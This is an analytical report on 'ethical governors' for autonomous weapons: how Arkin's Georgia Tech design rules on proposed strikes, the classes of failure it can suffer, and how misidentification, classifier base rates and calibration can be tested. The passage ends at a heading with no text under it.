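# How ethical governors for autonomous weapons fail, and how they are tested

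## How an ethical governor decides, and the ways it can fail

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person approving each shot. An ethical governor is a software component between the weapon's controller and its actuators, the parts that aim and release munitions. Whenever the controller proposes a lethal action, the governor checks the action against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, then permits, changes or blocks it. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs, including the Geneva Conventions, that limit how armed forces may fight.

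Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described the best documented governor in 2009. They built it at the Georgia Institute of Technology with money from the US Army Research Office. Dennis and Fisher report in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) that their field generally credits this laboratory with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The prototype ran only in simulation, on a simulated drone whose weapons had hypothetical performance figures. Its results therefore show whether a set of written rules produces the outputs its designers intended once someone supplies the facts, but they show very little about a real weapon in war.

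The ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which kept the machine within safe bounds. Arkin based the project on the hypothesis that autonomous systems could eventually fight more humanely than human soldiers. He expected them to compute faster, carry more kinds of sensors and draw on more sources of information than any soldier could.

### The law behind the rules

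Modern military law rests on four principles. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues take them from a deskbook for military lawyers. Military necessity requires that the use of force bring a military advantage. Distinction, which Arkin's group often calls "discrimination", requires attackers to tell combatants from non-combatants. Fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight count as non-combatants. Proportionality limits the harm an attack may do relative to what it gains. The ban on unnecessary suffering, also called the principle of humanity, prohibits inhumane weapons and inhumane treatment of civilians.

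Proportionality is defined in two ways. Arkin and colleagues describe it as avoiding more force than the military objective needs. *Compliance by Design I*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, uses the definition most lawyers would recognise, that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. An attack can meet the first definition but not the second. For example, one small bomb may be the least force that will destroy a target and still kill far too many bystanders to justify the attack. The 2009 prototype weighs predicted damage against the target's importance, so in practice it follows the second definition.

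The principles do not each correspond to one part of the software. Necessity is both a condition for considering lethal force at all and a score from 1 to 5 for a target's importance. Distinction is the first test a target must pass, and proportionality has its own module. The 2009 design sorts its rules into classes for necessity, discrimination, proportionality and double intention, plus a class for everything else, but has no class for unnecessary suffering. This is plausibly because the law deals with inhumane weapons earlier. As the Lieber Institute explains, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to review the legality of a new weapon, so an inhumane munition should never be fitted to a drone.

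Double intention is the philosopher Michael Walzer's amendment to the doctrine of double effect, which may excuse an attacker for killing innocents if their deaths were an unintended side effect. Walzer thought this too lenient, so he also required the attacker to intend to reduce civilian deaths and to accept some sacrifice to do so. For the governor, this means looking for a less harmful way to make an attack even when the first way it finds would be legal.

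Rules of engagement are orders that state when and how forces may use force on a particular mission. In the United States, commanders write them with military lawyers, and they must stay within the laws of war. They can be narrower than the law. For example, an order may forbid attacks outside a marked zone even where the law would allow them. In the Georgia Tech design, the laws of war only prohibit actions. The governor's obligations, including any reason to fire, come only from the rules of engagement.

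### From a proposed strike to a ruling

The controller sends the governor a proposed response, ρ, from the set P of everything the machine could do. The subset U contains the lethal actions that the law or the orders forbid. The governor must keep actions in U from reaching the actuators. It lets other lethal actions through and replaces those in U with the null response, in which the machine takes no lethal action. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a later account of the same project by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, adds that the governor may instead substitute an acceptable alternative.

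U has no list of its members, so the governor must determine from the facts of the scene whether the proposed action belongs to U. Most of the governor's machinery exists for that purpose.

The evidence generator starts the process by taking in sensor data, information about the target, the controller's proposed action, the boundaries of the mission area and any available outside intelligence. From these it produces logical assertions, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". It posts them on a shared store called the evidence blackboard. The generator recomputes the assertions every time the controller sends a new proposal, so earlier rulings do not carry over.

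The rules are stored separately, in two databases. Long-term memory holds prohibitions from the laws of war, which seldom change, and the 2009 design requires two separate authorisations ("two-key permission") before anyone may alter them. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, both prohibitions and obligations. Each rule is a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin, a switch that makes it active or inactive, plain English descriptions for the human operator, and a logical formula for the machine. For example, the English text of one rule forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. Its formula is TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark.

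The constraint marshaller fetches all the active rules and passes them to the constraint interpreter, the governor's reasoning engine. The interpreter matches the assertions on the blackboard to the terms in each rule's formula and computes which rules are true. The prototype's interpreter was a modest Lisp program, and its designers thought others could replace it with a more sophisticated engine without changing the rest of the governor.

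If the rules allow the strike, the collateral damage estimator predicts the unintended harm from each available weapon and release position and searches for an effective combination whose predicted harm is tolerable. The last component, the lethality permitter, passes the command to the actuators if it receives permission and blocks it if it receives a suppression message. When the governor blocks an action, it reports which rule was responsible to the planning software and the human operator, so that either can look for another course.

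### The decision rule

The governor applies four tests in a fixed order. It runs them only while military necessity exists, someone has authorised lethal force and someone has assumed responsibility.

1. The target must be sufficiently discriminated: the weapon's confidence about what it has found must clear a threshold that planners set before the mission. Otherwise it may not fire.
2. Every active prohibition must come out false. One true prohibition blocks the strike. If the reason is that a known target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor changes that person's status to non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. In other cases it reports the block and the system replans.
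3. At least one active obligation must come out true. If none does, the weapon holds fire and continues its mission.
4. The governor then optimises proportionality. It searches for the weapon and position that do the least collateral damage while still being likely to destroy the target, and it fires only if the damage stays within what the target's importance allows.

Write D for discrimination, F₁ to Fₘ for the prohibitions, O₁ to Oₙ for the obligations and K for a successful proportionality search. Then the weapon fires if and only if

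D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ K.

This formula fails open when the rule-writers forget a prohibition, because it has no check for missing rules and strikes that the prohibition would have stopped go through. When they forget an obligation, it fails closed, and the weapon doesn't fire in a case where the mission needed it to. Missing facts can also let a strike through. If no sensor or map has reported a hospital, there is no assertion that it exists, so the rule about hospitals comes out false and the strike passes that test.

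The third test is stricter than the law. As Arkin and colleagues point out, the laws of war contain permissions as well as prohibitions and obligations, so a soldier may often fire without being required to. The governor attacks only if an order obliges it to. On paper, this makes the machine more restrained than a lawful soldier, but the restraint depends heavily on whoever writes the obligations, because a broad one such as "engage enemy convoys" satisfies the third test for every convoy the weapon meets.

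The 2009 listing of the main algorithm goes straight from optimising proportionality to engaging the target, and refusal appears only in a separate routine for estimating damage. The later listing in Arkin and colleagues adds an explicit branch at that point, which engages if proportionality can be achieved and otherwise holds fire. The designers clearly intended a refusal both times, but a programmer who copied only the first listing could produce a governor that fires after its search has failed.

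### An enemy muster in a cemetery

The simplest published demonstration illustrates the second test. A simulated fixed-wing drone flies a set route on what the designers call a hunter-killer mission. It may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two marked kill zones. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two guided 500-pound bombs. No important targets are known to be in the area, so planners have given the likely ones a military necessity of 2 out of 5. For the demonstration, the designers set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, but they expected a deployed system to restrain its controller as well.

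Inside the first kill zone, the drone finds a muster of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. It identifies them confidently, and the controller proposes to attack. The evidence generator posts assertions that the target is discriminated, is a muster, lies within the kill zone and is near a cultural landmark. The constraint marshaller fetches the active rules, and the interpreter evaluates the prohibitions first. The ban on fighting outside the mission area evaluates to false because the soldiers are inside it. The cultural property rule evaluates to true because both parts of its formula are true, so the interpreter sends a suppression message and the lethality permitter stays shut. The planning software receives the name of the rule responsible so that it can inform the human commander.

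Arkin and colleagues based the scene loosely on a real event. It is appealing because the machine holds fire when the controller tries to shoot an identified enemy inside the zone, and a person can read the reason afterwards.

The demonstration is limited evidence because it exercises only one branch of the rule. The interpreter never reached the obligations, and the damage estimator never ran (a second published scenario, with a convoy near a hospital, covers those parts). Dennis and Fisher also observe that the case studies assume accurate identification and give the governor suitable information from the start. Here, someone had already decided that a cemetery is a cultural landmark and that the soldiers were close enough to it.

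The landmark rule protected the mourners only because of where they stood. If the same soldiers had held the funeral in an open field, the rule would not have applied, and any civilians among them would have depended on other prohibitions and on the damage estimate. The formula is also broader than the text it encodes, because it forbids attacking any identified target near cultural property, while the text forbids only attacking the property itself. The governor would therefore block some strikes near monuments that a careful lawyer might think lawful.

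### Other designs

Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory took a different approach with their consequence engine, which Dennis and Fisher also describe. Before acting, a robot uses an onboard simulator to predict the outcome of each option, including the probable movements of nearby people and other robots. It scores each outcome on how close any human comes to danger, how close the robot itself comes to danger and how near it gets to its goal, then takes the option with the highest weighted sum. The first version ran on small e-Puck robots and evaluated every possible action on a floor divided into sections. A later version, on humanoid Nao robots, sampled a limited set of options to save time.

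Unlike the governor in the cemetery, the engine can detect when doing nothing will let a person come to harm, and send the robot to intercept them. But its decisions depend entirely on the weights. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls the resulting sense of ethics extremely fragile, because a small change in the code, even a typing error that the computer accepts, could reverse the robot's priorities. Researchers have also worked on formally verifying a version of the engine. None of these experiments involved weapons.

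In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose a minimal system they call MinAI. A human chooses the target, and the weapon aborts if it unexpectedly detects a protected symbol such as the Red Cross, a protected site, a sign of surrender, or a person out of action near the aim point. It does not try to work out what is permissible. They regard Arkin's governor as the most advanced attempt at the opposite, "maximally-just" ideal, and they argue that reasoning about the full range of permissible acts, including proportionality, invites fatal errors that a narrower machine would avoid.

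Their description of the governor's logic as complex is a little unfair. The cultural property rule only requires two facts to be true together. Establishing the facts is harder, and the minimal system must do this too, though for fewer facts. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) shows a standard image-recognition program finding Red Cross markings on tents and trucks, and reports trials on people holding a white flag or raising their hands. Recognizing these signs is much easier than telling a farmer from a fighter, but a system that looks only for symbols, sites and surrender does not protect a farmer who carries no symbol. It also does not intervene over protected objects that the targeting staff already knew about, because Galliott and Scholz leave those to the human decision.

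Recent proposals mostly keep the governor's position in the system and change what sits there:

- *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces a line from Arkin's governor and the consequence engine to designs that combine learned estimates of risk with symbolic rules. It then proposes to judge a whole course of behaviour with a running measure of deviation, where earlier governors judged single actions or short plans.
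- *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) checks the mission decisions of a language model against written rules for guarding a checkpoint. One of them prescribes defensive monitoring whenever a person's intent is ambiguous, which is a null response under another name.
- *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a "legal interlock" that applies the rules of engagement before a system acts, and that can withhold force until the separate interlocks of several designated officers have all allowed it.

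### Whether any fielded weapon has one

No armed force or manufacturer is publicly known to have fielded a weapon with an ethical governor, but autonomous weapons are already in use. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot defence systems and loitering munitions of the Harpy class, all of which can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Some of these have been in service for decades. They have operating limits, such as when a gun may switch to automatic, but such limits do not evaluate each shot against the law as an ethical governor would.

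The official record is consistent with this, though it is now somewhat dated. The Pentagon created a review process for autonomous weapons in 2012, and *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) found that nobody had yet put forward a weapon that required it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers built-in limits as a way for states to reassure each other, cites work from 2020 in which the governor's technical challenges remained unsolved. Secret programmes may exist, but there is no public operational record for counting a governor's mistakes, so the failures below come from the design, the simulations and arguments about both.

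### Wrong permissions, wrong refusals and bad facts

A governor can allow an action that it should have blocked (a false permission) or block an action that was lawful and required (a false suppression). The closest published match to this distinction is a table by Devitt and colleagues, which covers a minimal protective system working alongside a human operator. The table lists the eight combinations of whether an object is protected, whether the operator identifies it as protected and whether the machine does. When the object is protected, protection fails in only one of four cases, where both the operator and the machine miss its protected status. When the object is not protected, the strike goes ahead in only one of four cases, where neither wrongly identifies it as protected.

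Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the operator overlooks a protected object 10% of the time and the machine 20%, independently of each other. Both overlook it in 2% of cases, one-fifth of the operator's rate alone. If the operator also mistakes 5% of lawful targets for protected ones and the machine 10%, again independently, at least one of them wrongly blocks the strike in 14.5% of those cases (1 − 0.95 × 0.90). A second veto therefore reduces false permissions but increases false suppressions. This trade-off is worse than the figures suggest if both vetoes depend on the same camera, because then their errors are not independent.

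In this table, a fully autonomous weapon has no operator. If its controller proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies, as in the Georgia Tech simulations, only the governor can block a strike, and the weapon carries out every prohibited strike the governor fails to block.

It also matters whether an error came from the governor or its input, because a governor can apply its rules correctly to false facts. The practical way to tell is to replay the case with the true facts. If the output is now right, the input was at fault. If it is still wrong, the governor has a missing rule, a badly written formula, a mistaken damage estimate or an error in the code.

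The cemetery example shows how bad input and a fault in the governor can lead to the same false permission. If the drone's map omits the cemetery, no assertion about a landmark appears and the prohibition evaluates to false. The drone then fires if an obligation holds and the damage estimate is acceptable. If the map is correct but someone has left the cultural property rule inactive, the drone fires under the same conditions, and better maps would not prevent it. The evidence generator is a borderline case because it belongs to the governor, while the sensors and maps that feed it do not. If the sensors report the cemetery correctly but the generator fails to turn the report into an assertion, the error is in the governor.

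Much of the criticism of governors is about their input. The central question in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is whether the machine can classify people correctly at all, given that a captured soldier must be protected and a civilian who takes part in the fighting may be attacked. Arkin and colleagues conceded around 2012 that accurate discrimination was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but assumed it would become possible. Human forces also struggle with this. In an analysis of more than 2,000 civilian casualty incidents that Devitt and colleagues cite, the great majority happened because people missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants.

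But some problems lie in the governor's own reasoning. Nallur argues that no known governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether a response is proportional. If he is right, even perfect sensors would not fix the fourth test, and the prototype's table, which matches levels of damage to levels of military necessity, only moves the judgement to whoever fills it in.

### Six classes of failure

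This report groups the documented failures into six classes by what goes wrong. The grouping is provisional and is not based on a published taxonomy. The closest official list, by Stumborg and colleagues, condenses 565 risk questions into 13 dimensions, but it covers the whole life of an autonomous system, from user training to audit logs, and most of that lies outside the governor.

Failures that harm non-combatants or infrastructure are mostly false permissions. The weapon hits people whom the law protects, or it hits hospitals, homes or monuments. The two are classed separately because harm to non-combatants tends to start with misidentifying a person, and harm to infrastructure with mispredicting a blast.

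Two classes of failure fit neither kind of error well. One is having no valid outcome, which happens when every available output, including holding fire, breaks some rule, or when the governor reaches no decision. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) constructs a series of such cases from the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill someone whichever way it goes. In each case, an autonomous device provably cannot meet the standards set for it. The Georgia Tech rule always gives prohibitions priority, so it produces an output when rules conflict, but that output may still violate an obligation.

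An infeasible output is a decision that the weapon or its supporting forces cannot carry out. For example, the 2009 algorithm includes an order to notify friendly forces to take a prisoner. A drone cannot take prisoners itself, and there may be no friendly forces within fifty miles.

A governor fails through inefficiency when its decisions arrive too late to be valid or when a pattern of false suppression makes the system useless for its task. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) criticises Arkin's governor as a bottleneck that could become a "functionality choke". Arkin's group intended the bottleneck, since the governor's purpose is to impose a second check before the weapon fires. The criticism holds only if that check is too slow or its result is almost always negative.

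Finally, a governor can harm its operators by either permitting or withholding fire. It may permit a strike on its own side's troops after a false identification. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Washington defence think tank CNAS, lists fratricide among the possible results when an autonomous weapon engages the wrong target. A governor may also default to the null response, holding fire, while an enemy attacks the people it was supposed to defend.

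| Failure class | Where in the governor it chiefly arises | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to non-combatants | Evidence generator, when it passes on a wrong classification of a person | The log records a valid target, and the casualties turn out to be civilians, wounded fighters or people who had surrendered |
| No valid outcome | Constraint interpreter, when active rules conflict or none fits the case | Every option breaks a rule, or the governor returns no decision |
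| Harm to infrastructure | Collateral damage estimator | Damage to buildings exceeds the estimate made before release |
| Infeasible output | Lethality permitter and the notices that go out with its ruling | A permitted action or an order to friendly forces remains undone |
| Inefficiency | Constraint interpreter and the estimator's search, through slow evaluation or overly broad prohibitions | Rulings arrive after the situation has changed, or lawful and required strikes repeatedly end in the null response |
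| Harm to operators | Evidence generator, when friendly troops enter as enemies; lethality permitter, when it withholds defensive fire | Friendly casualties from the weapon itself, or from an attacker it did not engage |

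## Misidentified people and harm to non-combatants

An ethical governor depends on other software to identify the people in front of the weapon. In the 2009 design, the perceptual system, which interprets sensor data, assigns each possible target a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a certainty value, λ. Before the mission, planners set a threshold, τ, for each class. If λ is below τ, the weapon can manoeuvre for a better view. If λ is high enough, the evidence generator posts the assertion that the target is discriminated. The later tests use that assertion rather than λ itself, so they treat certainties of 0.91 and 0.999 the same if both meet the threshold.

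Arkin's group said a major assumption of their research was that accurate target discrimination, with a measure of its uncertainty, would be available. They had not yet decided how the governor would combine that measure with outside intelligence. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the Sheffield roboticist Noel Sharkey therefore calls the governor a "back-end system" that has no sensors of its own and cannot tell a baby from a wounded soldier.

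A companion report, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, adds requirements that a person approve the classes of target in advance and that the weapon confirm a target's class again before it engages. The operator must also receive an explanation of how the system determines who is a combatant. These steps make it clearer who is responsible, but the second confirmation uses the same sensors and classifier as the first. Clothing that misled the classifier the first time will probably mislead it again.

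### How a wrong label passes the later checks

Suppose four farmers are walking down a track inside a kill zone with long tools over their shoulders. The classifier labels them a muster of enemy soldiers with a certainty of 0.93. The threshold is 0.90, so they pass the discrimination test.

The governor then checks the prohibitions. Those in the published scenarios concern places (the mission boundary, cultural property and hospitals), and none applies on a farm track. Even a rule against attacking civilians would evaluate to false, because its formula requires the target to be labelled a civilian and the classifier has supplied the opposite label. An obligation to engage enemy musters then evaluates to true.

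The damage estimator doesn't protect the farmers, because it counts expected non-combatant deaths among the people around the target, and here the farmers are the target. Mislabeling the farmers can endanger bystanders too. The Georgia Tech scenarios give a muster low military necessity, and at that level the prototype's table permits low collateral damage. A child whom the classifier correctly labels as a civilian could therefore die in an attack that had no military value, and the log would show a valid target and an acceptable damage estimate.

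All four tests rely on the same label, so a target that passes all four is hardly more likely to be a combatant than one that passes the first.

If the detector misses a civilian altogether, the weapon won't aim at her, but the damage estimate won't include her either. The estimate will therefore understate the expected civilian harm from a strike on a soldier beside her.

Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, argues that better cameras would not be enough. Before the governor can reason about a scene, the system has to represent it in terms the rules can use and pick out which facts matter. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a robot pulls a wagon out of a room to rescue its battery, but is destroyed because it did not consider the bomb on the same wagon. Its successor tries to deduce every consequence of pulling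 the wagon and is still deducing when the bomb goes off.

The Georgia Tech prototype avoids the second robot's failure by using a fixed vocabulary of assertions, which keeps it quick. However, a fact outside that vocabulary cannot affect the ruling. In judging whether a man on a city street is a target, the relevant facts might include what he is carrying, who is with him and what happened there an hour ago. Klincewicz points out that militants disguised as civilians make such cases hard even for soldiers. He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, but only with enormously complex software, which he expects to be easier to hack.

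### Base rates and thresholds

A classifier can be highly accurate and still flag as many civilians as combatants. If 50 people in a group of 1,000 are combatants, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both groups, it will correctly flag an average of 47.5 people as combatants. It will also wrongly flag 5% of the 950 civilians, which is another 47.5 people on average.

In general, if a share *b* of the population are combatants, and the classifier flags a share *s* of the combatants and a share *f* of the civilians, then

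P(combatant | flagged) = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, this gives 50% when 5% of the people are combatants, 95% when half are, as might happen near a front line, and about 9% when only 5 in 1,000 are. The classifier is the same in all three cases, so planners can learn very little from a single test-range accuracy figure about how many civilians the weapon would select in a market town.

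Planners can raise the threshold. The table below uses invented error rates to show the effect on the same 1,000 people.

| Threshold | Combatants flagged (of 50) | Civilians flagged (of 950) | Share of those flagged who are combatants | Combatants passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (*s* = 95%, *f* = 5%) | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Middle (*s* = 80%, *f* = 1%) | 40 | 9.5 | 81% | 10 |
| High (*s* = 50%, *f* = 0.1%) | 25 | 0.95 | 96% | 25 |

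A flagged civilian becomes a false permission if the strike passes the remaining tests, and a combatant who is passed over becomes a false suppression if the attack was lawful and the orders required it. Moving from the low threshold to the high one cuts the number of flagged civilians by a factor of fifty, but the weapon then fails to flag half of its lawful targets. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, which favours a high threshold, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough.

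The table also assumes a classifier that gives most civilians low scores. If it consistently mistakes some civilians for fighters, for instance because they carry hunting rifles, it may score them as high as any soldier. Raising the threshold would then remove soldiers from the targets but not these civilians.

The classifier's certainty value can be too high if combatants are rarer in the field than in its training data. Suppose developers trained it on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, and its scores were perfectly accurate for that mixture. A score of 0.95 then means that the image is 19 times as likely to show a combatant as a civilian (0.95 ÷ 0.05). But civilians outnumber combatants by 19 to 1 among the 1,000 people above, so the two ratios cancel, and a person with that score has only a 50% chance of being a combatant. A 95% chance in this population would require a score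 of about 0.997, which corresponds to a ratio of 361 to 1 (19 × 19).

A threshold that is sensible in one village may be reckless in another. Planners who set it before the mission need to estimate what share of the people in the area are fighters, but drones are often sent partly to find that out.

### Calibration

A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar settings, uses this definition and finds that calibration often breaks when the setting changes.

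Testers measure calibration on images whose true labels they know. They sort the predictions into bins by score, then compare the average score in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. A reliability diagram plots these two values against each other, and the points for a perfectly calibrated detector lie on the diagonal. *MARVEL* (2026) uses these diagrams to compare six classifiers of medical images. Three of the rival methods were overconfident, meaning that their scores exceeded their accuracy, and two were underconfident.

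A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each by the number of predictions in its bin:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − average scoreᵢ|.

For a weapon, the expected calibration error can hide dangerous overconfidence because it averages over all detections. In a set of 1,000 detections, for example, 900 might fall below the firing threshold and be perfectly calibrated, while the other 100 have an average score of 0.95 but only 70 are correct. The expected calibration error is then 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5 percentage points, but the gap is 25 points in the only bin that can lead to firing. Testers should therefore check calibration separately for scores above the threshold, and do so for each class of target.

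Nothing ensures that a classifier's raw scores are calibrated. Many classifiers use the softmax function, which exponentiates the network's outputs and divides each result by their sum. The scores look like probabilities because they are positive and add up to one. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) examines a network that judges whether an image contains a vehicle and finds its scores too close to zero and one. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) applies a statistical test to a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. The test rejected calibration even on the training images (a statistic of 533 on 18 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001). This shows that the scores are miscalibrated, but not by how much.

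Developers can usually fix the scores by fitting a correction on labelled images that the network did not train on. The correction works for images of the same kind, but in war nobody has labelled images from a place where the weapon has never flown, under smoke and weather that nobody can predict. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) studies this problem of a new setting without labels and finds that existing methods, which estimate accuracy from data gathered in the old setting, overestimate it in the new one.

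According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a detector in a new setting may give high confidence scores to wrong detections or low scores to right ones, and the pattern can differ by class, object size and region. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes radar detectors as tending towards overconfidence, including high confidence in the wrong class, when echoes differ from those in training. Overconfidence is more dangerous for civilians than underconfidence because it can push wrong detections above the confidence threshold.

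Driving research offers the closest evidence on thresholds. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares work by two groups. Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one collection of road scenes and tested it on another, where most of its errors at the chosen threshold were missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated a detector for foggy streets, which made its confidence more accurate, but the detector still located objects less accurately in fog. Both groups tuned their thresholds once, on familiar data, and kept them for the new conditions, so neither could guarantee how much the detector would miss there. A governor whose planners choose τ from trials in clear weather has the same weakness. The weapon holds fire if the governor misses soldiers, but the damage estimates are too low if it misses civilians.

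### Surrender, wounds and civilians who fight

A soldier who raises his hands to surrender still looks like a soldier. A classifier may correctly label him a soldier with 99% confidence, but deliberately shooting him would be a war crime. No confidence threshold for that label can fix this, because the law protects him for what he has just done or what has happened to him. Civilians, conversely, lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting and regain it when they stop, with no change in how they look.

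The 2009 algorithm, as published, reclassifies surrendered and wounded targets only after a prohibition has blocked the strike. If no active prohibition covers surrender, or the sensors fail to report it, the governor never reaches that step.

This puts the burden of proof on the person surrendering. The weapon needs high certainty before it treats someone as a combatant, but after that only a positive sign of surrender will stop it. A more protective design would set separate, very low thresholds for surrender and injury, so that even a 20% chance of surrender would make the weapon hold fire. This would produce more false suppressions, and enemies could exploit it by faking surrender or injury.

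In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) at the German armed forces university in Hamburg look at how a weapon could recognise non-combatants. They note that most carry no emblem, so a drone would have to infer their status from posture, injuries and movement in ordinary or infrared video. It is hard to tell a wounded soldier on the ground from a healthy one lying in ambush, because the two can look much the same from above, yet the law protects only the wounded soldier.

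Hinck and colleagues also consider fitting every portable weapon with a radio tag, so that an attacking system could treat people without tags as protected. Every manufacturer would have to take part, and armies would have to retrofit the weapons they already own. An army that left its tags off would make its soldiers look like civilians to the system. Because the tag marks the rifle rather than the person, the system could also still target a soldier who has been shot and is lying on his rifle.

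Civilians who join the fighting are even harder to identify, because doing so often depends on judging their intentions. In the civilian casualty incidents that Devitt and colleagues discuss, misidentification often happened because people read hostile intent into behaviour or linked intelligence to the wrong person or place. A machine trained on those people's decisions could learn to make the same mistakes.

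A person can also surrender after the governor's last ruling, while the munition is in flight. Hinck and colleagues want munitions that can destroy themselves or request an abort if they detect a protective sign after launch, but the 2009 governor cannot control a weapon after it leaves the aircraft.

### Tests for misidentification

The basic test is a labelled trial, in which the weapon's perception system observes people whose status the testers already know. Actors can play soldiers, farmers, medics and armed guards from a script, which then serves as the test oracle, the reference testers use to determine the correct output. Combat footage is more realistic but makes a weaker oracle, because someone has to establish afterwards who each person was, which is sometimes impossible.

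Testers should report results separately by height, camera angle, light, weather, clothing and crowd size, because a pooled average can hide the fact that a classifier works well at noon but fails at dusk. Testers should also report separate error rates for combatants and civilians, so that planners can recalculate the share of wrong selections for the population they expect to find. The same trials supply the data for calibration curves. A later section covers how many trials it takes to bound a very low error rate.

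Next, testers can degrade the sensors with blur, dust, fog or a dirty lens. Accuracy will fall, and the system's certainty should fall with it. If it does, targets drop below the threshold and the weapon holds fire. If accuracy drops to 60% while the certainty scores stay at 0.95, the system has failed, whatever its accuracy in good conditions. Changing the type of sensor also matters because, as Devitt and colleagues note, an infrared sensor may not distinguish a coloured marking such as a red cross.

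Look-alike trials use things that resemble targets but are not, such as tools shaped like weapons or civilian clothes in military colours. Decoy trials test whether the system accepts an imitation target as real. People who did not build the classifier should design both kinds of trial, because developers tend to test the confusions they have already thought of.

In the last group of tests, a person's status changes after the weapon has identified them. An actor drops his rifle and raises his hands, or falls and stops moving, at different moments before and after the governor's ruling. Testers record whether the system updated the person's status in its log, how long the update took, and whether the weapon could still have stopped the attack. Each scene needs a matching one in which the status does not change, such as one where a soldier lies down to aim. Otherwise a system could pass by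 treating everyone on the ground as wounded.

### Results from 2026

Recent measurements on military imagery fall well short of this programme. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) made four altered versions of a collection of 1,700 drone photographs containing more than 4,100 labelled objects. They trained a separate copy of YOLOv11-small, a small, fast detector, on each version.

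| Version of the images | Precision | Recall | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 0.732 | 0.671 | 0.603 |
| Simulated thermal | 0.752 | 0.623 | 0.680 |
| Simulated night vision | 0.713 | 0.662 | 0.701 |
| Mild fog, blur and contrast changes | 0.624 | 0.555 | 0.694 |

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. In the mild fog, more than a third of the detections were wrong and the detector missed 44.5% of the objects. Even at the best recall in the table, about a third of the objects went undetected.

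Shuvo and colleagues rank by mAP50, which averages precision over many confidence thresholds and all the classes. It counts a detection as correct if its box and the true box overlap by at least half of the total area they cover. The foggy images rank second of the four by mAP50, although they have the worst precision and recall. A weapon runs at one threshold, so precision and recall, in the first two columns, are a better guide to what it would do.

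The detector recognises seven classes: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. It has no civilian class, so it can only mislabel a farmer as a soldier or miss him. If it misses him, the damage estimate leaves him out. The experiment measures how well a small detector finds military objects, but doesn't test whether it can tell civilians from soldiers. The "thermal" images are also artificial. They are ordinary photographs with brightness converted into false colour, so a warm body in shadow would look cold. Each detector was tested in the same condition it was trained on, so the figures don't show what happens when conditions change unexpectedly.

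Two other studies used look-alike drones instead of people. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three vision-language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash) directed defenders against approaching drones, some of which were civilian. Each model confused civilian and hostile drones at least once. Claude classified one white quadcopter as harmless, citing its camera housing, while Gemini classified the same quadcopter as hostile, citing its propeller guards.

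More capable models may avoid some of these errors. In the examples that *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) reproduces, a near-frontier model recognised civilian camera drones and advised against assigning defenders to them. A low-cost model ranked the same drones by arrival time and assigned defenders to them, and its quoted reasoning doesn't mention their appearance. These examples were selected, so they don't give an error rate, but they suggest that results from small models understate what the strongest models can now do. However, a drone that has to run its software on board may be limited to a small model.

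### Sharkey's objection and Arkin's reply

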